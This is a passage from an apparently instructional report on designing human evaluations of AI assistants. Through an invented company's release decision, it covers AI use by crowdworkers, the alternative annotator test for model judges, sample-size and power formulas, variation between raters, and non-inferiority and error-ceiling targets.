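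More recent work on Prolific is mostly reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) bases its title's conclusion on a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, but also reports that researchers routinely approve such submissions. Workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented, so the survey may have missed some abuse by new accounts. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis that found little sign of chatbots so far. Two of the analysis's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company, but an outside researcher called the work rigorous.

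Trained contractors also use AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors said that companies had dismissed many of their colleagues for doing so. Another contractor admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately choosing the worst one.

Most of these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. Raters who only click on the better reply have less reason to use a chatbot, but they also leave no text to check for signs of one. If several raters consult the same chatbot, they will agree with each other more, so high agreement doesn't show that they made their own judgments.

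In the 2023 experiments, asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Showing text as an image is less effective now that chatbots can read images. Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model doesn't work well, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom the researchers' strictest test identified as having used one admitted it.

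Prolific sells two newer checks, one for AI-written text and one for automated browsers. In Prolific's own tests, the text check had a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and 98.7% of the responses it flagged were AI-written. As with rare error flags, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged responses when AI use is rare. If only 2% of responses were AI-written and the check caught them all, people would have written nearly a quarter of the responses it flagged. The browser check, launched in February 2026, caught all five AI agents that Prolific tried. It presumably wouldn't catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer on their phone and clicks the same one.

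For comparisons, recording how raters read may be more useful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses an interface that reveals text only as the rater moves the mouse over it. The paper uses it to study how people make decisions, but it would also identify raters who chose without reading. A rater could still paste both replies into a chatbot if the interface allowed copying.

The invented company tells raters plainly not to use AI, blocks copying and records their reading times. It also calls each rater once and asks about two recent choices, which someone who never read the replies would struggle to explain. It then compares each rater's verdicts with those of a few popular chatbots. If one rater matches a chatbot far more closely than the others do, the company asks that rater about it, but it doesn't exclude anyone on that evidence alone.

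### Deciding whether a model can stand in for a rater

The company might prefer to use a model openly. A good agreement score isn't enough to justify doing so, because nobody has established how high that score should be. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with the people it would replace. Their test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 examples that they have all judged.

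The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that rater or the model is closer to the rest. On a yes/no flag, for instance, "closer" means giving the same answer as more of the other raters. Here is an invented example with 100 outputs.

| Rater left out | Model closer to the other two | Left-out rater closer | Equally close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 70 |
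| C | 8 | 22 | 70 |

The model is at least as close as A on 84 outputs, and A is at least as close as the model on 86. The test allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper, and here we set the allowance, ε, at 15 percentage points. A's lead of 2 points is significantly smaller than that, so the model beats A. It also beats B. C leads by 14 points, which is too close to 15 to rule out chance, so the model doesn't beat C. We correct the significance tests for multiple comparisons.

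A model passes if it beats at least half the raters, and this one beats two out of three. The model was at least as close as the three raters on 84%, 90% and 78% of outputs respectively. The mean of these shares, 84%, is the average advantage probability, the chance that the model's judgement is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and nine of the datasets had at least one combination that passed. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck. But the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and current ones would probably do better. A company that tries several models should use some of its examples to choose one and run the test on the rest.

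A model passes the test if it is about as close to the raters as they are to each other, so passing doesn't show that its judgments are right. If the raters all miss confident factual errors, a model that misses them too will pass. Careless raters also make the test easier to pass, because they are easier to beat. For a fault that appears in 3 outputs out of 100, a model that never flags anything would nearly always match the humans. The paper suggests a modified version of the test for such unbalanced labels.

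The main risk for the invented company is that the judge model may be accurate on average and still favour one system, as the Remote Labor Index's automated judge favoured GPT-5.5. The company should therefore check whether the judge's errors favour the candidate or the baseline, and repeat the check whenever the judge or either system changes. A judge that passes could save a lot of money on routine checks between releases, but the company still has people judge all 400 prompts before it decides whether to release the candidate.

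## How many prompts and how many raters

The company tested 400 prompts. The right number depends mostly on the smallest difference that would change the decision. A study with too few prompts will probably miss a real improvement, but a larger study isn't always worth the money. If the company would keep the current release unless people preferred the candidate at least 55% of the time, it has no reason to pay for a study that can detect a 51% preference.

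### From a win rate to a number of judgements

Suppose that the rater picks a winner in every judgement and that the judgements are independent. If people preferred neither system, the observed win rate from n judgements would have a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The candidate's lead is significant at the 5% level only if its observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%.

Now suppose the true win rate is 50% + δ, where δ is the preference margin. If researchers repeated the study many times, 90% of the observed win rates would be higher than a point 1.28 standard errors below the true one. The study has 90% power if that point sits exactly at the threshold for significance:

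δ − 1.28/(2√n) = 1.96/(2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the formula becomes n ≈ 1.96/δ².

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgements for 80% power | Decisive judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 57.5% | 0.075 | 349 | 467 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,567 |

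Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. Raising power from 80% to 90% halves the risk of missing a real difference and takes only about a third more judgements.

Ties increase the number of prompts needed. If raters call a tie on 20% of prompts, the company needs about 330 prompts to get 263 decisive verdicts. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't change that number. It lowers a 60% win rate among decisive verdicts to 58%, which is harder to detect, but the ties also make the scores less variable, and the two effects cancel out.

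### Ratings, flags and the rule of three

The same reasoning works for ratings. If d is the smallest difference in mean rating that matters and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of prompts for 80% power is

n ≈ 7.85 × s²/d²

The company's paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.1, so detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 240 prompts for 80% power, or about 320 for 90%. If each system answered a separate set of prompts, the company would need about 415 prompts per system for 80% power.

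For two flag rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs per system for 80% power is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Flag rates to tell apart | Outputs per system for 80% power | Outputs per system for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 580 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 1,520 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 3,100 |
| 2.5% and 3.5% | 4,560 | 6,110 |

The last row has the serious error rates that the company observed. The table's figures don't account for pairing, which reduces the number of outputs needed when the same prompts tend to cause errors in both systems. With as much overlap as in the company's results, a paired comparison would need about 23% fewer outputs.

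Sometimes raters find no errors of a given kind. If a share p of outputs has the error, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if raters flag none of 300 outputs, the flag rate is below about 1% at the 95% confidence level. A single flag would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

By the rule of three, finding no flags in 300 outputs puts the 95% upper limit on the flag rate at about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that writes 100,000 replies a month could still produce 1,000 with the fault. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 outputs without a flag. The limit applies to flags, and raters may miss errors. If they catch only 60% of them, the error rate could be as high as 1.7% even with a flag rate below 1%.

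### Lee on nearly tied systems

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied the win-rate formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% power. Margins were that small for 14.2% of pairs in a set of image comparisons and 41% in a set of code comparisons.

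Most of the Arena pairs were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.321, which 26 votes are enough to detect. But a company comparing a new version with the previous one, or anyone comparing the current leaders on Arena, is more likely to face a close pair than an easy one.

Lee also compared Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena, and Lee concludes that curated prompts make small differences easier to detect. The evidence for this is weak, because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair. The calculation therefore can't separate disagreement between voters from differences between prompts on Arena, although it can on MT-Bench. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench, at 0.285, and three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, but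 15 pairs are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if curation does help, the company would be detecting differences faster on prompts that its users don't send.

Lee's result on how to divide a budget between types of prompt is more solid. In Lee's model, the information in a judgement is roughly proportional to δ² for its type of prompt, so a plan that takes fewer judgements from some types will do badly if the difference between the systems lies in those types. Lee proves that when the difference is spread over many types, sampling each type in proportion to its share of use protects best against the worst case, and no other plan improves on it by more than a constant factor.

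When a few types account for most of the difference, it can help to test a little of each type first and then spend the rest of the budget on those with the largest gaps. Lee tried this by resampling existing votes. On Arena it gave no benefit on average and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which would rarely change a conclusion.

This two-stage method tests whether the systems differ on any type of prompt, which is slightly different from testing whether one is better overall. If half of all requests are order questions and half are complaints, a candidate that wins 60% of the first and 40% of the second has an overall win rate of 50%, but there are still differences for the method to detect. For a release decision, the company is better off using prompts in their real proportions.

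### Planning from a pilot

Lee advises teams to collect 30 to 100 decisive judgements first, estimate the margin δ from them and put it into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgements.

A win rate of 56% from 50 judgements has a 95% interval from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, 66 judgements would be enough. If it is 52%, the study needs more than 6,500. If it is 42%, the baseline is better. A candidate with a true win rate of 55% would tie or lose in more than a quarter of pilots this size, so the company might abandon a worthwhile improvement before testing it properly.

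Fifty votes are enough to tell a large margin from a small one, but not to tell 0.02 from 0.08, as a company comparing two closely matched models needs to do. In the Arena data, margins after the first 50 votes correlated at 0.93 with the final margins, but most of the model pairs had large margins.

It is safer to take δ from the decision and use the pilot to estimate the other inputs to the calculation. A pilot gives a reasonable estimate of the share of ties and of how much ratings vary. With 50 paired ratings, for example, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.7 to 1.55 times the estimate if the differences are roughly normal. The required number of prompts is uncertain by the same factor, and a company can plan for that range.

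### Studies with 100 examples or fewer

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) found that clear preferences emerged from fewer than 100 examples. Proofreaders ranked three models' summaries of 100 articles from each of three news collections. Of the nine resulting win rates, five were 79%, one was 90% and one was 68%. The formula gives only about 31 judgements for a 79% win rate, so this result is expected for systems so far apart.

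The other two win rates were 58% and 54%, which by the formula require about 410 and 1,640 judgements. Shaib and colleagues call the 54% a weak preference. They tested stability by drawing 50 of the 100 articles at random, 1,000 times, and report that the winner never changed. This is surprising for the 54% pair, because chance should have reversed the winner in many of the draws. The test also shows only whether results on 50 articles match results on the 100 they came from, so a new set of 100 could still produce a different winner.

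*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) used a similar test on speech systems for Indian languages. About 500 sentences were enough to reproduce the full ranking of three systems almost exactly, while five or seven systems needed about 1,000. The ranking stabilised well before the scores became precise, so a team that needs only a rough ranking can use fewer sentences than one that needs to measure the gap between adjacent systems.

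The wording of the question can matter more than the sample size, because a larger sample doesn't correct a badly chosen question. In the summarisation study, StableLM beat GPT-4 on 21% of articles from one collection when proofreaders ranked the summaries overall, and on 76% when they chose the one that best captured the main details.

Small samples were normal until recently. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed rating experiments from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. With typical variation between raters, three raters and 100 items had adequate power only for differences of about 0.8 points or more on a five-point scale. The paper estimated this by simulation, which also works for designs too complicated for a formula. The researcher generates artificial data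 with the difference they want to detect, runs the planned test, repeats both steps thousands of times and counts how often the test detects the difference.

### Why 1,200 judgements are not 1,200 independent ones

If the candidate's reply invents a Saturday opening, all three raters see the same mistake, so their votes tend to go the same way. To work out how much the second and third votes add, the company can split the variation in judgements into three parts. Some prompts suit the candidate better than others, some raters like the candidate more than others do, and the residual is everything else, including carelessness. If R raters share the work evenly and m of them judge each of n prompts, the variance of the average judgement is roughly

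prompt variance/n + rater variance/R + residual variance/(n × m)

Extra raters on the same prompts do nothing to reduce the first term. Leaving the rater term aside for now, let ρ be the prompts' share of the remaining variance. This is the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. The design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent judgements, is

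1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three raters and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so the company's 1,200 judgements are worth about 667 independent ones.

| Raters per prompt | Design effect | Independent judgements that 400 prompts are worth | Independent judgements that a budget of 1,200 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 571 | 857 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 667 | 667 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 769 | 462 |
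| 10 | 4.6 | 870 | 261 |

However many raters the company adds, the ratings of a single prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements, so 400 prompts can never be worth more than 400/0.4 = 1,000. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme example with model judges. Ten ratings of an item by the most self-consistent model were worth 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were worth 1.123.

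Even a small correlation between judgements matters when many of them share an item or an instruction. In *AMEL* (2026), models made 8,387 judgements of 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within an item was only 0.066, but it made the total equivalent to about 870 independent judgements. Lee considers a study in which all judgements share a correlation of 0.001, which might happen if all the raters read the same misleading instruction. However many judgements that study collected, they would be equivalent to at most 1,000 independent ones, fewer than the 1,051 needed to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power.

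Clusters can also come from the prompts. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), people checked 480 model outputs from only ten medical questions, 48 per question, and the sample-size calculation allowed for this clustering. The company would have the same problem if a few customers had written most of its prompts.

The company's intervals already allow for the overlap between raters because they use one verdict per prompt. The extra raters make each verdict less noisy. In the earlier model of disagreement, a true win rate of 60% appeared as 56.7% with one rater per prompt and 58.6% with a majority vote of three. Detecting it with 90% power would take about 580 prompts with one rater each, or about 360 prompts with three raters each, which is nearly 1,100 judgements. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an analysis of translation ratings, similarly found that,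 for the same budget, rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Three raters can still be the better choice if prompts are expensive. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one judgement, the most precise design for a given budget has about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) raters per prompt. With ρ = 0.4, that is three raters when a prompt costs as much as six judgements, which it might if someone has to remove personal details and check the files. The company also needs three raters for its two-out-of-three rule on error flags.

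### Raters are a sample too

The rater term is easy to forget because it doesn't shrink when the company adds prompts. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. Every rater judged every output, so the researchers could separate the sources of variation.

| Source of variation in the ratings | Share |
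|---|---|
| Some raters give higher scores than others | 29.1% |
| Raters disagree about particular sentences | 22.9% |
| Some sentences get higher scores than others | 7.3% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

When every rater judges every system, differences in strictness cancel out in comparisons. The remaining variation between raters was small, but it made the results unreliable because the raters disagreed about which systems were better. One rater strongly favoured outputs with more emojis. A standard test found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of systems significant, but a test that treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population found none significant. Removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three.

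With only three raters, that test has very little power, so it doesn't show that the systems are equally good. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

The company's interval of 53.2% to 61.8% for the win rate allows for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of raters, so it describes how the same raters would judge new prompts. Suppose the candidate's win rate varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Including this variation in the interval gives roughly the following results.

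| Raters who share the work | Standard error from prompts and raters together, in percentage points | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 45% to 70% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 50% to 65% |
| 30 | 2.9 | 52% to 63% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 53% to 62% |

All four designs use 1,200 judgements. Dividing them among 30 people requires little beyond the extra screening and training, and it improves the result more than adding a fourth rater to every prompt would.

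### More prompts or more raters per prompt

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulations to study this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026). From five sets of human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, they simulated a large pool of human answers, a model A that answers as the people do, and a model B whose answers contain added noise. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. They looked for the smallest total that showed, at the 5% significance level, that A was closer than B to the human answers.

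The result depended on the scoring method. One score measured how often a model matched the majority answer. Another compared the full distribution of answers, so it treated a 60–40 split among the raters differently from a 90–10 split.

| Labels | Smallest budget when scoring the majority answer | Smallest budget when scoring the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
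| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google's research blog, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five raters per item are often not enough and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice fits studies of how raters' opinions divide. When a study aims to find the majority answer, the team's results mostly favour more items with one or two raters each.

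A win rate also gains more from extra prompts than from extra raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that extra raters make each item's score more precise, but a small change in two scores usually doesn't change which system wins.

The very high numbers of raters in the last column deserve some scepticism. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only about eight comments. That works in the simulation because model B gets the same proportion of noise on every item. Real systems do better on some prompts than others, and eight prompts would give little information about which kind users send. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best number of raters for scoring the spread was between one and eight on all five sets of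 labels. They also note that they haven't tested the findings on newly collected data.

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, so the researchers resampled whole batches with their raters. The total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight scores they tried, and to 1,000 for three others. The best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for one measure of the spread of answers, but stayed at one for the majority answer.

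The researchers tried only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, rather than exactly fivefold. On the chatbot conversations, tracking raters made the p-values larger but left most of the required budgets unchanged. Still, a company whose raters each judge many outputs will probably need more data than the simple formulas suggest.

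For the invented company, ten or more raters make sense only for questions meant to measure how opinion divides. If 40% of people find a joke insulting, the share measured with three raters has a standard error of 28 percentage points, and with 25 raters it is still 10. The company can't afford 25 raters for every output, but it can send the few outputs that any rater flagged as insulting to a larger group.

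### What 400 prompts can detect

Calculating a study's power from the difference it found only restates the p-value. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, instead reports the smallest effects its design could detect. Below are the smallest detectable effects for the company's study, assuming ties on 20% of prompts and ignoring both variation between raters and the pairing of flags.

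| Measure | Detectable with 80% power | Detectable with 90% power | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties as half | 56.3% | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| Difference in mean rating | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Candidate's rate of serious errors, if the baseline's is 2.5% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 3.5% |

The study was large enough to detect a moderate preference. It would have had about a 61% chance of finding a significant difference if the true win rate were 55%, but only about a 14% chance if it were 52%. Card and colleagues point out that small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. Here the observed win rate has to reach about 54.4% to be significant, so if the true rate were 52%, any significant win for the candidate would show a margin over 50% at least twice as large as the real one.

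Results for a single type of prompt are much less precise. If 40 of the 400 prompts are complaints, the company has 80% power to detect a preference on complaints only if the true win rate for them is about 70% or higher.

The study would probably miss a serious error rate in the candidate that was twice the baseline's. If an error never appeared in the candidate's 400 outputs, the rule of three would put its flag rate below 0.75%, which could still be too high for dangerous medical advice. Another 1,200 judgements would improve the win rate estimate most if the company used them on 400 new prompts, but even 800 prompts would be far too few to tell 2.5% from 3.5%. For that, the company would do better to have raters check several thousand more outputs for serious errors only, without ratings or comparisons.

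## Setting targets and deciding whether they were met

The invented company has its results and now has to decide whether to release the candidate. Before collecting any judgements, it wrote down three targets, all of which the candidate has to meet:

- a mean rating no more than 0.1 points below the baseline's
- a win rate above 50%, counting each tie as half a win
- serious error flags on fewer than 5% of outputs

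If the company had waited for the results, someone could have set each target just below the candidate's score.

### Where a target can come from

The rating and win-rate targets depend on the baseline's results in the same session, so strict raters or hard prompts affect both systems and are unlikely to decide the outcome. The main risk is a slow decline over several releases. If each of five releases may lose up to 0.1 points against the one before, the fifth could be half a point worse than the original release. Comparing the current release with an older one every few releases would reveal this decline.

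A human professional's score is a sensible target when the assistant will do work that the company would otherwise pay someone to do. Raters should judge the professionals' replies in the same session as the assistant's, without knowing who wrote each one. The human replies should come from several people, because one unusually good or careless writer would distort the target.

A ceiling on errors can come from what the errors cost. Suppose that each reply saves the company $1 of staff time and that a serious error costs $15 on average to put right. The assistant then loses money if more than one reply in 15, or 6.7%, has a serious error. But the target applies to flags. If raters catch 60% of serious errors and wrongly flag 1% of clean outputs, as in the earlier example, an error rate of 6.7% produces a flag rate of

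0.6 × 6.7% + 0.01 × 93.3% ≈ 5%

An expert also reads every output that any rater flagged for dangerous advice, whatever the overall rate.

### Why a mean of 4.0 is a poor target

The meaning of a target such as "a mean rating of at least 4.0" depends on the raters, even though the target looks stricter than a comparison with last month's release. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares published human evaluations with repeat runs by other laboratories. In one study, five raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score the readability of questions and answers about children's stories, and another laboratory then repeated the task with five raters.

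| Who or what wrote the questions and answers | Original mean | Mean in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| The new system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| An older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

The new system, the older system and the human-written text all reach 4.0 with the original raters, but only the human-written text does in the repeat. The order stayed the same, and the new system's lead over the older one hardly changed, from 0.63 points to 0.71, so a target based on the older system would have given much the same result both times. A target of "within 0.3 points of human text" would have been met the first time and missed in the repeat, because that gap grew from 0.24 to 0.53. The original raters had scored the human text almost at the top of the scale, which left little room for a gap.

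Harder prompts can lower a mean in the same way, and scores from model judges have a similar problem. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, explains that its judge sees all the models' replies to a prompt together, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same pool.

Error rates can change even more when a study is repeated. In another study that Belz and colleagues describe, two raters checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Both raters found an error in 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. When new raters repeated the study, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the best system became the worst. Language models given the same task flagged errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, which suggests that the original order was right and that the new raters were unusual.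 Even so, one system would have met a 20% ceiling in the original study, and none would have met it in the repeat.

The company's 5% ceiling therefore applies only to its own flag definitions, raters and two-out-of-three rule. Before reusing the ceiling with new raters, the company should test them on some old outputs.

### Conditions on the interval

The candidate's observed flag rate of 3.5% is below 5%, but its true rate may not be, so each target has to be a condition on the confidence interval.

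| Kind of target | What the company wants to show | Condition on the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | People prefer the candidate | The lower limit of the win rate is above 50% |
| Non-inferiority | The candidate's ratings are not worse by more than an accepted amount | The lower limit of the rating difference is above −0.1 |
| Ceiling on errors | Serious flags are rare enough | The upper limit of the flag rate is below 5% |

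Non-inferiority testing comes from drug trials. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives guidance on these designs, which drug developers mostly use when they can't run a trial to show superiority. The accepted loss is called the non-inferiority margin. The European Medicines Agency recommends fixing the margin in the trial protocol and requires it to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds. It says that no single rule for choosing a margin covers every situation. The company chose a margin of 0.1 because a loss of that size equals one output in ten dropping by a point, which it would accept in return for a system that people prefer.

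A candidate can be non-inferior and still be worse, as it would be if the interval for the rating difference ran from −0.08 to −0.02, which is above the −0.1 margin but entirely below zero. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, advises describing a treatment with this kind of result as statistically inferior by an amount that isn't clinically significant. The company should describe its result just as plainly, especially since a very large study could detect a tiny loss in almost any new release.

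The company could also have set a non-inferiority target for errors. A draft EMA guideline covers this use, which it calls "non-inferiority of risk profiles". With a margin of 2 percentage points, the candidate would have missed the target, because the interval for the difference in serious flags runs from 1.1 points below the baseline to 3.1 points above it.

### The verdict on the candidate

| Target | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
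|---|---|---|---|
| Rating no more than 0.1 below the baseline's | 0.18 higher | 0.07 to 0.29 higher | Met |
| Win rate above 50% | 57.5% | 53.2% to 61.8% | Met |
| Serious flags below 5% | 3.5% | 2.1% to 5.8% | Not shown |

A result of "not shown" doesn't mean that the candidate failed. The candidate's true flag rate could be 3%, which is acceptable, or 5.5%, which isn't. The company could say that the candidate had failed only if the whole interval were above 5%.

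The baseline's 10 flagged outputs give an interval from 1.4% to 4.5%, so it meets the ceiling. The two systems differ by only four flagged outputs, which is too few to conclude that the baseline is safer. With 400 outputs, a system can have at most 11 flagged and still pass.

If the observed flag rate stayed at 3.5%, a little over 800 outputs would bring the upper limit below 5%. But a study of that size would miss the target about half the time, because even if the true rate is exactly 3.5%, the observed rate will be higher in about half of all samples, pushing the upper limit above 5%. The company needs about 1,500 outputs for an 80% chance of meeting the target, and about 1,950 for a 90% chance. With 400, its chance was only about 25%, so it should have expected this result.

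Under its own rule, the company keeps the current release for now. Next, it reads the 14 flagged outputs. If they don't lead to any changes, it can have three raters check each of 1,500 new outputs for serious errors only, which takes 4,500 judgements.

### Requiring every target or any one of them

Because the candidate has to meet all three targets, the company doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A candidate that makes too many errors has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing the error target by luck, however many other targets there are. But requiring all three also makes good candidates fail more often. If the three tests were independent and each had 80% power, a candidate good enough to meet all three targets would pass only 51% of the time.

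If meeting any one target were enough, a poor candidate would have three chances to pass by luck. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing would rise from 2.5% to about 7.3%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. For three targets, the company would use 98.3% intervals, and the interval for the win rate would run from 52.2% to 62.8%. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on steering language models that use tools, similarly used 98% intervals because it tested five claims that two methods were equivalent.

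An "any one" rule would be too risky for this release, because a candidate that raters preferred would pass however many errors it made. The rule makes more sense for a claim such as "better in at least one of our three languages".

### Early looks and late breakdowns

If two systems are equally good and the company tests for a difference at the 5% level after 100, 200, 300 and 400 prompts, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 13%. To allow for stopping early, the company can schedule the tests in advance and use a stricter threshold. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, the threshold for each of four tests is a p-value of about 0.018. The company can safely check during the study whether files open and raters pass the hidden checks, as long as nobody sees which system is winning.

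Adding data after a near miss causes the same problem. Suppose the company collects another 400 outputs, adds them to the first 400 and tests the flag rate again. If the true rate were exactly 5%, this second chance would raise the probability of passing from about 2.5% to about 4%. Testing a new sample on its own is cleaner.

Breaking results down by type of prompt also makes it more likely that a difference will be significant by chance. If the company tests ten types and the systems are equally good on all ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will be significant. Suppose the candidate loses 27 of 40 comparisons on complaints, which has a p-value of 0.04. If somebody picked out complaints after seeing all ten results, the p-value corrected for ten tests is 0.38.

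The company still shouldn't ignore the complaints. Schuff and colleagues distinguish exploratory questions, which generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them. The company now has a good hypothesis to test on new complaints, namely that the candidate is worse at them. *PRISM* reports a similar case. Its equivalence margin of 7 percentage points came from a reviewer after the researchers had seen the main outcomes, so the paper calls that analysis exploratory even though all five intervals fell inside the margin.

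Reiter (2021) warns that researchers can easily adjust their hypotheses and analysis in ways that readers and reviewers would struggle to detect. A dated plan makes such changes visible.

### When "no significant difference" can mean "equal"

The company's p-value of 0.48 for serious errors doesn't show that the two systems are equally safe. The company would need a different kind of test to claim that they are.

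*TextSeal* (2026) shows how to support a claim that two versions of a text are equally good. TextSeal adds a hidden statistical mark to a language model's text, and its developers wanted to show that readers couldn't tell the difference. Three raters compared marked and unmarked versions of each output. Across 1,000 Chinese samples, at least two of the three preferred the marked text in 84 cases and the unmarked text in 74. A majority called both good in 514 cases and both bad in 272, and there was no majority in the other 56. A test on the 158 samples where a majority preferred one version found no significant difference (p = 0.47).

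The paper also runs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore, defined here as less than 5 percentage points. In the Chinese results, the marked text leads by 1 point, with a 90% interval from about −1.1 to 3.1. (Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval because they combine two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The whole interval is within 5 points of zero, so the claim of equality holds.

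With only 50 samples, five preferences for the marked text and four for the unmarked would also show no significant difference. The interval would run from about −8 to 12 points, which is much too wide to support a claim that the two texts are equally good.

*TextSeal* treats ties as direct evidence that raters couldn't distinguish the texts. That is less convincing for the "both bad" answers, since a rater can dislike both texts and still see that they differ.

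### When preference and errors rise together

People preferred the candidate to the baseline, but in the sample it had more flags for serious errors. Both results can be right. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that user satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an assistant seems without being a valid measure of its accuracy.

The company can start by checking whether raters preferred the faulty outputs. Only the candidate had a serious error on 11 prompts, and only the baseline had one on seven. In the worst case, where raters chose the candidate on all 18, counting the 11 as losses would lower its win rate to 54.8%, with an interval from 50.4% to 59.1%. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on raters missing errors. The company still has to consider how severe the errors are, which this calculation doesn't account for.

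If the errors have a common cause, engineers can fix it, but the fixed version is a new candidate and needs testing on new prompts. If most of the errors are in medical answers, the company could confirm the pattern on new data, then release the candidate for other questions and keep using the baseline for medical ones. If the errors are scattered and mild, the company may decide that the ceiling was too strict. It should then disclose the change and apply the new ceiling to a later study.

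This decision should rest with someone who is responsible for harm to customers and isn't on the team that built the candidate. The company should name that person before the study starts. A doctor or lawyer should be able to block a release over dangerous advice in their field, whatever the win rate. For safety-critical errors, the 2026 review recommends expert review, outside verification, conservative thresholds and a way to escalate borderline cases. The evaluation team should report the results and the uncertainty without combining them into a single score.

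### What happens when other people repeat a study

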